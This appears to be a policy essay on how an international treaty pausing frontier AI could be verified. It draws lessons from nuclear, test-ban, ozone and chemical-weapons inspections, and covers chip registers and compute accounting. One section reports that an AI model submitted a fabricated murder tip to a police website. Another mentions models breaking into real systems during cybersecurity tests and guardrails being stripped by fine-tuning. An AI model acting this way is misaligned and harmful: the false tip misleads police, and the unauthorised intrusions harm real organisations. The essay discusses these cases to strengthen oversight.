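Safeguards aim at the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, and the agency defines both phrases with numbers. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, set at 8 kg of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. The detection goal depends on how long it would take to turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

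Iran's stockpile shows how these measures apply. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. That stockpile contained at most 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. By November 2026 the agency had been unable to verify it for about 17 months, although the detection goal is one month.

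An AI body could set similar numbers for computing power, but the number of chips worth tracking would depend on how often inspectors visit. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and the treaty bans training runs of 10²⁶ operations. A forbidden run then takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A laboratory could complete it between two visits with about 32,000 chips if inspectors came every 90 days, or about 96,000 if they came every 30 days. The parties would have to choose the number of chips and the inspection interval together, and revise both as chips and training methods improved, which happens much faster than changes in the amount of plutonium in a bomb.

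### When inspectors cannot rule out cheating

Paragraph 19 of the model agreement is probably the most useful part of the nuclear model for an AI treaty. It lets the Board report a state to the Security Council if the agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" to weapons. The Board does not have to prove that the state built or tried to build a bomb.

Carlson traces the clause to the negotiations that produced the model agreement. The negotiators thought it unrealistic to expect proof of diversion, since inspectors are much more likely to find signs of suspicious work than an actual weapon. They also wanted to protect states from accusations over trivial matters. The Board must therefore consider how much assurance the inspections have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure it. If the state fails to use that opportunity, the Board has a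 further reason to act.

In Carlson's view, ignorance alone does not justify concluding that a state has diverted material. The Board needs enough evidence to think diversion more likely than not, and it must seriously investigate any reasonable explanation. But if a state refuses to cooperate, the Board can find non-compliance without deciding whether it diverted material, because the refusal itself defeats the purpose of the agreement. The state can take most disputes about the agreement to arbitration, but not a finding under paragraph 19.

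An AI treaty could let its council act when the secretariat "is not able to verify that no prohibited training run has taken place", which would cover a laboratory that deletes its logs. But the clause works in the nuclear field because inability to verify is unusual. In 2023 the nuclear agency drew conclusions for 189 states. If an AI secretariat began work without an inventory of chips or access to data centres, it could not verify any laboratory's compliance, and a council majority could condemn whichever laboratory it chose. The clause should take effect only after the secretariat has completed a baseline inventory and shown that it can verify the work of laboratories that cooperate.

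Drafters also have to decide what happens when someone other than the inspected party destroys the evidence. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. In November 2026 the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran argues it cannot discuss monitoring while under military threat. The four Western governments pressing Iran reply that no technical obstacle now keeps inspectors out.

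The same could happen in AI if a government sabotaged a rival's data centre and then complained that the training logs were missing. Carlson notes that the model agreement covers cases in which a state has good reason to restrict access temporarily, such as a major safety problem. The state and the agency must then promptly arrange another way to do the inspection. An AI treaty should have a similar rule with a deadline, so that a laboratory could delay an inspection after an attack but not avoid it indefinitely.

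### The Board's record

Carlson counts six states that the agency reported for non-compliance before 2025: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. The cases below include most of the contested ones, along with South Korea, which the Board did not report.

| State | Board's decision | For–against–abstaining | Report to the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Non-compliance, 1 April 1993 | 28–2–4 | At once |
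| South Korea | Serious concern but no finding, November 2004 | No vote | None |
| Iran | Non-compliance, 24 September 2005 | 22–1–12 | 4 February 2006, by 27–3–5 |
| Syria | Non-compliance, 9 June 2011 | 17–6–11 | At once |
| Iran | Non-compliance, 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | 9 September 2026, by 23–3–8 |

In North Korea, inspectors' samples did not match what the government had declared about its plutonium, and the government refused them access to two suspected waste sites. The Board quickly concluded that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted, and this conclusion turned out to be well founded. But the Security Council did little more than ask North Korea to cooperate, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

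The Syrian case concerned a building that Israel had destroyed in 2007. After years of Syrian obstruction, the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board's finding against Syria passed with the votes of fewer than half its members, since abstentions don't count. Russia and China voted against it, and the Security Council took no action.

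South Korean scientists separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, in one experiment to 77%, without declaring the work. Carlson explains why an undeclared activity may not amount to non-compliance. The Board first presumes that the omission could be part of a plan to divert material, and the state has to show otherwise. The Board then considers how much material was involved, how the work would fit into a weapons programme, and whether the state has cooperated. Carlson attributes the South Korean omissions, and similar ones in Egypt, to problems such as poor training and a national regulator without enough independence.

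### Iran, 2025 and 2026

The latest Iranian case began when inspectors found uranium particles at places Iran had never declared. On 31 May 2025 the Director General, Rafael Grossi, reported that three of these places had been part of a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. Because Iran had given no credible explanation, the agency could not tell whether the material still existed outside safeguards.

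The Board adopted a resolution on Iran on 12 June 2025, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso voting against, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025). In the resolution, the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board found Iran in non-compliance and, separately, found that the agency could not verify that no nuclear material had been diverted. The Board postponed the report to the Security Council that the Statute requires, and Israel attacked Iran the day after the vote.

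Snapback had already restored the UN's earlier sanctions when the Board passed another resolution in November 2025. Iran responded by cancelling an agreement on how inspections of the bombed sites would resume (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran had let inspectors into nearly all its undamaged facilities at least once since the June attacks, but in February 2026 it wrote that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable", Newsday reported. A new war with the United States and Israel began on 28 February.

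By June 2026 the agency could not draw a conclusion even about material Iran had previously declared. The Board noted this in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a resolution it passed by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions, but again did not report the case. Iran allowed no inspections over the summer. The Board reported the case on 9 September, with Russia, China and Niger voting against.

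Grossi then asked the Security Council in October for immediate access. The only inspections in the following quarterly report were at the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had not damaged (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

### What the separation protects

Because the inspectors' report was separate from the vote in the Iranian case, Grossi's staff could keep reporting what they knew and what they could not check while the Board put off its own duty for almost 15 months. A government could also vote against the finding for diplomatic reasons without denying that the uranium particles existed. If the inspectors had needed the Board's agreement on every fact, the delay might have weakened their reports as well.

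Separating the report from the vote protects the staff from political attack less than it might seem to. In a note to the agency, Iran urged it to return to a "strictly technical posture" and warned of politically motivated conclusions. Iran could point out that the Board had asked for the May 2025 report. A secretariat that publishes on a fixed timetable, whether or not the council wants a report, would be less open to the complaint that its conclusions are political.

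Critics often cite South Korea, an American ally, as evidence that the Board spares the friends of powerful members. The suspicion is reasonable, since Washington was pressing for action against Iran at the time. The cases did differ in scale, because Iran had hidden a programme that included enrichment plants, while South Korea's scientists had produced less than a gram of enriched uranium. But the Board had no agreed test for non-compliance, so it could not show that it would have treated an American rival the same way.

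The delay over Iran is better evidence of politics, because the Board had already made its finding. In a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the United States, Britain, France and Germany acknowledged that members had delayed to give Iran time to choose another path. They said of the agency's staff, "They have done their job – it's time that the Board do the same."

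A serious argument for such patience is that an accused state can punish the agency by withdrawing access, as Iran did after the November resolution, and inspectors then know less than before. In Iran, patience brought no lasting improvement in access, but the two wars make it impossible to know whether an early referral would have done better.

An AI treaty can't allow so much time. At the pace METR reported, AI time horizons would grow about eighteenfold in 15 months. The treaty could make a finding take effect after, say, 14 days unless the council voted to postpone it, which it could do only once. Governments would still have some room for diplomacy, but they would have to use it publicly and quickly. The treaty should also list the facts that separate a minor breach from a serious one, such as the amount of compute involved and whether the laboratory concealed it.

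A deadline cannot prevent a veto at the last step, the Security Council's decision. When the Board reported Iran in September 2026, Murphy noted that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto its decisions. The United States also has a veto, so a treaty that left punishment to the Council would have no penalty for a breach by an American or Chinese laboratory unless that laboratory's own government agreed to one.

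### An "IAEA for AI"

Politicians and company leaders began calling for an IAEA for AI in 2023. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries share in the benefits of AI. It could start small, as the IAEA did when its safeguards covered only research and small power reactors. States that failed to meet the agency's standards would lose access to advanced chips.

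Belfield argues that major governments already accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, in reply to critics who say governments agree far less about the dangers of AI than they did about nuclear weapons in 1957. Belfield adds that independent tests will supply evidence about how serious the threat is. This is a good reason to set up joint testing but a weaker reason to expect agreement on a pause, since Trump and Xi's agreement to share information on AI dangers has not led to one.

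Another objection is that AI is software, which inspectors can't count the way they count uranium. Belfield answers that training runs are physical and that their chips come from a very concentrated industry. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Inspectors could therefore monitor training runs as they monitor enrichment.

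Belfield concedes that the argument weakens if better algorithms or distributed training reduce the need for large data centres. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's 2026 models suggests that better algorithms are already reducing that need. Inspectors of training runs also do not control what happens to a model afterwards. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safety guardrails with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes still favours an international body like the IAEA, but one that would rely partly on security features built into chips. Belfield's answer remains fairly strong for a pause on the largest training runs, but is much weaker for a ban on a dangerous capability.

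Some critics say the IAEA has already failed. Belfield replies that most assessments credit it with building agreement on safeguards and detecting non-compliance. The record supports a narrower claim. The agency missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War, and governments then gave it stronger tools for finding undeclared work. Its inspectors later raised well-founded alarms about North Korea, Iran and Syria. The system's failures since then have mostly happened because the accused state shut inspectors out or the Security Council did not act on their findings.

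A more basic difference is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires full safeguards only of states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China voluntarily accept inspections of some civilian facilities, and the Board has never found either in non-compliance. An AI agency would have to inspect these two countries first because they have the leading laboratories. The IAEA's experience with Syria or South Korea is therefore poor evidence of whether the United States or China would accept a ruling against its own laboratories.

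## Getting evidence the accused cannot withhold

Iran could stop most of the International Atomic Energy Agency's work there by shutting inspectors out, because the agency's best evidence came from inside Iranian plants. A body judging an AI pause would have the same weakness unless it got some of its evidence from sources the accused did not control. It could run its own sensors, rely on independent scientists or use intelligence from governments. Treaty bodies have tried all three, with very different results.

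### The test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, watches for them with a planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Some stations record shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans or very low-pitched sound in the air. Others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. By the end of 2025 the organisation had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, or 91% of the 337 planned facilities, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

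An underground explosion sends seismic waves through the earth whether or not the government responsible cooperates. North Korea's first nuclear test, on 9 October 2006, was hard for the monitoring network to detect because the explosion was small, probably under a kiloton, and only about half the planned facilities were running. More than 20 seismic stations recorded it anyway. About two weeks later, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada, about 7,500 km away, detected traces of radioactive xenon consistent with a release from the test site.

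The xenon mattered because a large conventional blast also shakes the ground, so seismic readings alone could not show that the explosion was nuclear. But by the time the xenon reached Canada, the United States had announced that its own air samples contained radioactive debris, and the Security Council had already imposed sanctions. The Council could act that quickly because North Korea had announced the test. The episode is therefore good evidence that the network can detect a small explosion, but poor evidence that its data would settle a dispute with a government that denied testing.

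In such a dispute, the CTBTO's staff would supply data and leave the verdict to the member states. The organisation's data centre processes the recordings and, within hours of a suspected nuclear explosion, sends every signatory the event's location, time, depth and magnitude, according to a CTBTO factsheet (2026). Signatories can also have the raw data. The treaty's protocol gives member states the final judgement on what an event was, and a CTBTO conference paper (2025) likewise describes the data as something states use to verify compliance.

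This rule protects the staff, who never have to accuse anyone. It also lets a government that distrusts Vienna's analysis do its own. The drawback is that nobody gives an official answer, so two governments can read the same recording differently and both say the network's data supports them. A site inspection might settle the matter, but the treaty's council would have to vote for it, and the council does not exist yet.

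The council is missing because the treaty is not in force. Of its 188 signatories, 179 have ratified it, but it takes effect only after 44 named states with nuclear technology have all done so. Nine of those 44 have not, including the United States, China and Russia. The CTBTO is therefore still legally a preparatory commission, though it has nearly 300 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. This is fairly encouraging for AI because it shows that governments can build a monitoring system and run it for decades before the treaty it serves takes effect.

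But provisional status leaves room for a host to withhold data. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian military test range on the White Sea, several radionuclide stations in Russia stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian official responded that sending it was voluntary. Stations in other countries kept working, and this redundancy is the network's main protection, because a host can't shut off its neighbours' stations. Maintenance problems threaten the network more gradually. More than 130 stations needed repairs or other technical support in 2025, some equipment is past its useful life, and the members have frozen the budget for 2026 and 2027 in cash terms.

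### CFC-11 and the independent scientists

The best-known breach of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, was discovered without inspectors. By 2010, every country was supposed to have stopped producing CFC-11, a gas once used to make insulating foam. Scientists kept measuring it at remote sites to track the ozone layer's recovery.

Their method resembles the nuclear agency's accounts of material in a plant:

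emissions = natural loss + change in the atmosphere's stock.

Suppose the atmosphere holds 5,000 kilotonnes of the gas and natural processes destroy 2% of it a year, or 100 kilotonnes. If the stock falls by only 45 kilotonnes, emissions that year must have been 55 kilotonnes. Old foam and refrigerators emit some of the gas every year, so the sign of a breach is an unexplained rise in emissions.

In *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018), Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. A simple model put the rise in emissions at 13 ± 5 kilotonnes a year, or about 25%. More detailed simulations suggested that changes in the upper atmosphere might have made the increase look up to twice as large as it was. Reported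 production had been close to zero since 2006, so the most likely explanation was unreported production.

The global figures could not show which country the emissions came from. In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (2019), Matthew Rigby and colleagues used data from stations in South Korea and Japan that happened to be downwind. They traced an increase of about 7 kilotonnes a year to eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei. This accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Nobody could trace the rest with confidence, because large parts of the world had no station near enough. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had talked to Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11. Those interviews revealed the industry responsible and its motive, which air samples could not.

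The Protocol's Implementation Committee, ten governments elected by the parties, handles such cases. A party can bring a complaint about another party or report its own difficulties, and the secretariat can raise problems it finds in the annual reports. The Committee looks for an amicable solution and sends recommendations to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. A government involved in a case may not help draft the recommendation on it. The nuclear agency has no such rule, but an AI treaty could copy it almost word for word.

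The Committee played little part. It works mainly from the production and consumption figures that governments report, and China reported no forbidden production. No government lodged a formal complaint, and no finding of non-compliance followed. The parties instead discussed the emissions at their general meetings in 2018 and 2019, asked their scientific and technical panels to investigate, and pressed for better enforcement and monitoring. China inspected factories and closed some illegal production, though it reported finding much smaller quantities than the air measurements implied.

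Emissions fell nonetheless. By 2019 the global total was back to roughly its level before the rise, and emissions from eastern China had dropped too. The timing suggests that publicity and Chinese enforcement worked, and China never had to accept a verdict of guilt. But Beijing had little to lose by punishing the culprits, which seem to have been small firms already breaking Chinese law. A national champion or the state itself might breach an AI pause, and the government would then be much less likely to correct the breach quietly.

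The case was also slow. About five years passed between the rise in emissions and the paper that revealed it, and locating the main source took another year. Independent research on AI can move faster, since academics and groups such as METR test new models soon after release. But outsiders can test only models they can access, and a pause would mostly concern unreleased ones. Kaplan pointed out that outsiders' estimates of training compute have usually been too high even for released models.

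### Borrowed intelligence in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 km. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them. UNSCOM had no satellites or spies of its own. Governments lent it most of its experts, the United States flew a U-2 reconnaissance plane for it, and Israel and other countries passed on leads.

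This help mattered a great deal in the search for biological weapons, which Iraq denied having made. Information from abroad showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the medium used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq could not account for all of it, and in July 1995 it admitted producing biological agents. The next month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also put the agents into weapons, and handed over a large store of documents.

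The arrangement ruined UNSCOM's claim to be neutral. American newspapers reported in January 1999 that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Barton Gellman then reported in *The Washington Post* that US agents, without telling UNSCOM, had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from its monitoring cameras. The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing, and UNSCOM never went back.

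The spying was only one of the causes of UNSCOM's collapse. Iraq had obstructed inspectors from the beginning, and Russia and France were already losing patience with sanctions. But Iraq had long called the inspectors spies, and the revelations showed that this was partly true. Governments that wanted to end the inspections could now attack the inspectors instead of defending Iraq's obstruction.

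The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in December 1999 with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees paid out of Iraqi oil revenue. Its head, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but refused to give them any in return. UNMOVIC entered Iraq in November 2002 and carried out 731 inspections before the American-led invasion in March 2003. Blix later said that his teams had visited about three dozen sites suggested by intelligence agencies and had found something at only three, none of which had weapons of mass destruction.

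Blix was also willing to contradict the governments that supplied the leads. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, had shown the Security Council satellite images of trucks at a munitions depot as evidence that Iraq was clearing the site before an inspection. Nine days later, Blix told the Council that the movement could just as easily have been routine. UNMOVIC's caution did not prevent the war, but it proved well founded when American investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

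An AI body should therefore accept tips from any government, pay its own staff and share nothing with governments beyond its published reports. It should never base a finding on a tip that its staff have not checked. Some governments will share less on those terms, so some hidden sites may go undiscovered. That loss is probably worth accepting, since an American tip about a Chinese laboratory would persuade nobody in Beijing without independent confirmation.

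### What an AI secretariat could see

A nuclear test sends seismic waves and gas across borders, but a training run leaves far less evidence outside the building. Satellite images and electricity records can reveal a large data centre and its rough size, but they cannot distinguish a forbidden training run from heavy customer use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

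A register of chips is a better place to start. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue for tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread a training run over several sites. Inspectors could begin at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. No such international register exists yet, and it would miss any chips that a state had hidden before the first count.

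Future chips might report their own location. A chip would exchange signed messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so if a message and its reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. The method works only if chips keep their signing keys secret, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips are secure enough.

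Inspectors need to know what the chips are doing as well as where they are. Researchers propose compute accounting, in which a data centre logs its work and inspectors confirm as much of the log as they can. The unconfirmed chip time must be too little for a forbidden run. In the earlier example, a run of 10²⁶ operations took about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 200,000 such chips has 18 million chip-days in 90 days, so inspectors would have to confirm at least 84% of them. For a country with a million chips, the figure is nearly 97%. If better methods allowed the same model to be trained with a third of the compute, the country's figure would rise to about 99%.

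That requirement is severe, though slightly less so than it looks from the arithmetic, because scattered periods of unconfirmed time are hard to combine into one efficient training run. Scher and Thiergart propose making this harder by limiting the data that can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast connections to one another but a slow connection to everything else, with enough capacity to send a model's answers to users but not for the constant exchange that training needs. To check this, inspectors would need to see the wiring but none of the company's code.

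Inspectors could confirm the log in several ways. They could rerun a sample of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. They could use power meters to check whether the declared work accounts for the electricity used. They could also use network taps to copy the data passing between chips, then compare it with the declaration. Baker and colleagues count six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, power and similar sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own, but warn that a determined state could probably get round the technical ones until there is much more research and testing.

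Network taps would also revive the problem that ended UNSCOM, the use of inspections for spying. A device that reads the traffic inside a rival's data centre is well suited to stealing the rival's models, and after Iraq no government would accept an assurance that nobody had tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues therefore want both sides to vet the devices, which would analyse the data confidentially on site. The secretariat would receive only an answer such as "the work matches the declaration", not the underlying data.

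This makes the CTBTO's rule hard to apply to AI. States can judge a seismic event for themselves because they all have the recordings, but no laboratory will let every member state see its training data. If only the device's answer leaves the laboratory, governments have to trust either the device or the people who read it. The closest substitute would be a device designed jointly by experts from rival countries, with each side keeping copies to take apart.

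### Evidence about the model itself

Evidence of how much computing a laboratory does could prove that it kept training during a pause. But it would reveal little about whether a new model can do something dangerous, which many triggers would depend on. A body ruling on a capability trigger has to test the model, and it can do that only with the laboratory's help.

Outsiders already test unreleased models by voluntary agreement, and some proposals would place evaluators permanently inside the laboratories. A treaty would also have to ensure that the laboratory hands over the right model. Scher and Thiergart describe a sealed environment on the chip that runs only code both sides have approved and reveals neither side's secrets to the other. It could confirm that the tested model is identical to the one in use. In 2024 they expected simple versions soon, but thought existing chips might not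 withstand attacks by a well-funded state. Even a perfectly secure environment would not ensure that the test measures danger well.

People can report some of what instruments miss. An engineer may know that a laboratory has relabelled its research or ignored an alarming result, neither of which a power meter can detect. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and Baker and colleagues consider them ready to implement, though of uncertain effectiveness. A violation is more likely to be reported when more people are involved. If each participant had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 18% with 20 participants and 87% with 200. Real colleagues influence one another, and a state can choose loyal staff or threaten their families, so the true chances may be much lower. As AI takes over more of the research, there will also be fewer people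 who could report a violation.

| Evidence | Status in late 2026 | What it can reveal about a trigger | What it can reveal about a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | No international register; counting could start now | The most compute a laboratory could use | Missing or undeclared chips |
| Power and satellite data | In use | Very little about capability | A large undeclared site, or activity at a site that should be idle |
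| Checks on chip use | Mostly research | The size of a run, if the trigger is compute | Work that does not match the declaration |
| Test access to models | In use, by voluntary agreement | Dangerous capabilities | A model in use that differs from the approved one |
| Incident logs | In use, but dependent on disclosure | Whether a listed type of incident has happened | Late or missing reports |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Ready to set up internationally | Internal test results; AI's share of research | Hidden or mislabelled work |
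| National intelligence | In use | Occasional leads | Leads on hidden sites and work |

So most of the evidence a laboratory can't easily withhold is evidence of a breach. To judge whether a pause has been triggered, an AI body will depend heavily on what laboratories choose to disclose, unless the treaty gives it the right to test models and read logs.

### The Philadelphia tip

A small incident in 2026 shows the problem with that dependence. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the form for tips. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but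 had not ruled out submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Anthropic's own report instead gives 8 October as the date it shared the finding. The police called the delay "unacceptable". By their dates it lasted 81 days, and Anthropic did not know what its model had done for the first 72.

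Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police found the tip after Anthropic told them about it. It was in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The police, who were the injured party, had held the evidence all along, but until then they had no reason to connect an anonymous message with an AI company. An inspector with full access to their files would probably have missed it too.

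The tip did little harm, and no sensible treaty would stop the world's AI research over it. But suppose the treaty's trigger for a pause were an agent taking unauthorised action on a government system, and a far more capable model had done something similar. The body judging the trigger would have learned of it almost three months late.

Outsiders also had little means of checking the other cases Anthropic disclosed with the tip. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says these cases had "minimal real-world impact" but does not name the organisations involved, to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and because the organisations asked not to be named. These are good reasons for keeping the names from the public, but not from a secretariat bound to secrecy.

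An earlier search shows that a company can miss incidents even when it looks hard for them. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and reported three on 30 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth, from January, which that search had missed. Staff came across the relevant set of transcripts in August while assembling material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The Philadelphia tip, which Anthropic considers much less severe, turned up 19 days after it published that result.

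The preparation for METR suggests that an outside review can improve a company's reporting before the review starts, because someone has to gather the records. A public log of incidents is a weaker check. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, runs one. Its entry on the break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September and lists three victims between April and July. It omits the January case because Anthropic did not publish it until 9 September.

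A treaty that only set a deadline for reporting known incidents would have applied to nine days of the 81-day Philadelphia delay. To shorten the other 72 days, the treaty would have to require laboratories to keep complete records of what their agents send to the outside world, and let the secretariat search those records without waiting for a report. It could also require each laboratory's network to attach an identifying mark to agents' traffic. The operators of the police website could then have seen on 18 July that the tip came from Anthropic.

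## Starting an inspection and naming the violator under the Chemical Weapons Convention

A right to search a laboratory's records is of little use if the laboratory's allies can stop the search from starting, or if nobody has the authority to say afterwards who broke the rules. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a strong safeguard against blocked inspections, though no government has ever used it. The Convention's members were divided for years over the authority to name the violator in Syria.

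### Inspections of private companies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member states. The 41 members of its Executive Council serve for two years, and as a rule 16 of the seats go to countries with large chemical industries. About 500 people work in the Technical Secretariat, most of them for no more than seven years. The limit stops staff from spending a career pleasing the governments that influence their promotion, but it also means the organisation loses experienced inspectors. Turnover might harm an AI body less because AI expertise goes out of date quickly, though many of the people leaving would look for work at the AI laboratories.

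The OPCW (2025) adopted a budget of €82.9 million for 2026. Of this, €33.2 million is for verification, which is less than a quarter of what the nuclear agency spends on safeguards. Members expect voluntary contributions to pay for most of the work in Syria, so the most disputed investigations depend on donors who often have a stake in the result.

Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary commercial uses, so the OPCW also inspects private chemical plants. These inspections are the closest precedent for inspecting AI companies. Each government passes a law requiring owners of the relevant plants to admit inspectors, and declares those plants every year. In Britain that law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which DESNZ, the energy department, administers. Inspectors check that a plant matches its declaration and is not making the most dangerous chemicals. Sites that make those chemicals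 legally, such as for research, get at least 24 hours' notice, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authority had counted 383 inspections in India by June 2024.

The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, down from 241 per year before the pandemic. India (2025) objected to the cut, and the budget restores the number to 241 for 2027. Roughly 5,000 plants are subject to inspection, so the average plant could wait more than 20 years for a visit, although inspectors visit riskier plants much more often.

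An AI treaty could use the same legal arrangement, with governments declaring data centres and national laws giving inspectors access. Routine visits don't require anyone to accuse a company, which makes them much easier to accept. But a chemical inspector looks for a short list of substances that should not be there, while a brief visit to a data centre would establish little unless inspectors could also check its logs.

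### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

Routine visits cover only declared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article therefore lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse. The accuser must explain its suspicion and supply the information behind it, but it can withhold the exact location until shortly before the accused state must be notified.

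The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, an annex, sets the timetable:

| Hours from the team's arrival in the country | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before, or earlier | The director-general gives the accused state the request and the location |
| 0 | The team presents its mandate at the point of entry |
| 12 | The state starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
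| 24 | The state accepts the proposed perimeter or offers a wider one |
| 36 | The team reaches the perimeter, watches the exits and can take air and soil samples |
| 108 | The state lets the team inside, even if the two sides have argued about the perimeter for the full 72 hours allowed |
| 192 | The inspection ends, if the team entered at hour 108 and used its full 84 hours |

The team sends a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to base and a final one within 30 days of the inspection. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may be on the team. The accusing state can send an observer. The accused state may turn the observer away, but the refusal goes into the final report.

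A state can therefore have five days' warning before inspectors enter. It would be hard to remove every trace of a nerve agent from a building in that time, but an AI laboratory could stop a training run and delete its logs in minutes. Watching the exits would help little, since inspectors are not allowed to search staff or their private cars, and someone could carry out a copied model on a few drives or send it over the network. An AI treaty would need a duty to preserve all records from the moment the notice arrives, with copies of the logs already stored where the laboratory cannot alter them.

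Declared sites have a faster timetable. The team must reach the perimeter of a declared plant within 24 hours of landing, and the briefing before entry may take no more than three hours. Inspectors could therefore enter within 27 hours of landing, which is another reason for governments to register data centres in advance.

### Protecting trade secrets

Once inspectors are inside, the inspected state can limit what they see through managed access. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can also restrict sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals, ask inspectors to pick a random share of the buildings to inspect, or, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to a room. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation.

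A chemical inspector loses fairly little when the computers are logged off, but at an AI laboratory the computers hold most of the evidence. The limit on sample analysis is a better model for AI. A chemical instrument can reveal that sarin is present without revealing the recipe for a company's new pesticide. The jointly vetted monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose for data centres would work on the same principle.

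The annex also lets a state protect its national security, but not to conceal a breach. The 1998 US law implementing the Convention goes further and lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security interests, a right the Convention does not contain. The United States would very probably claim the same right for its frontier laboratories, so negotiators should settle the exception in the AI treaty and check each country's implementing law before the limits take effect.

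### Votes to stop and votes to start

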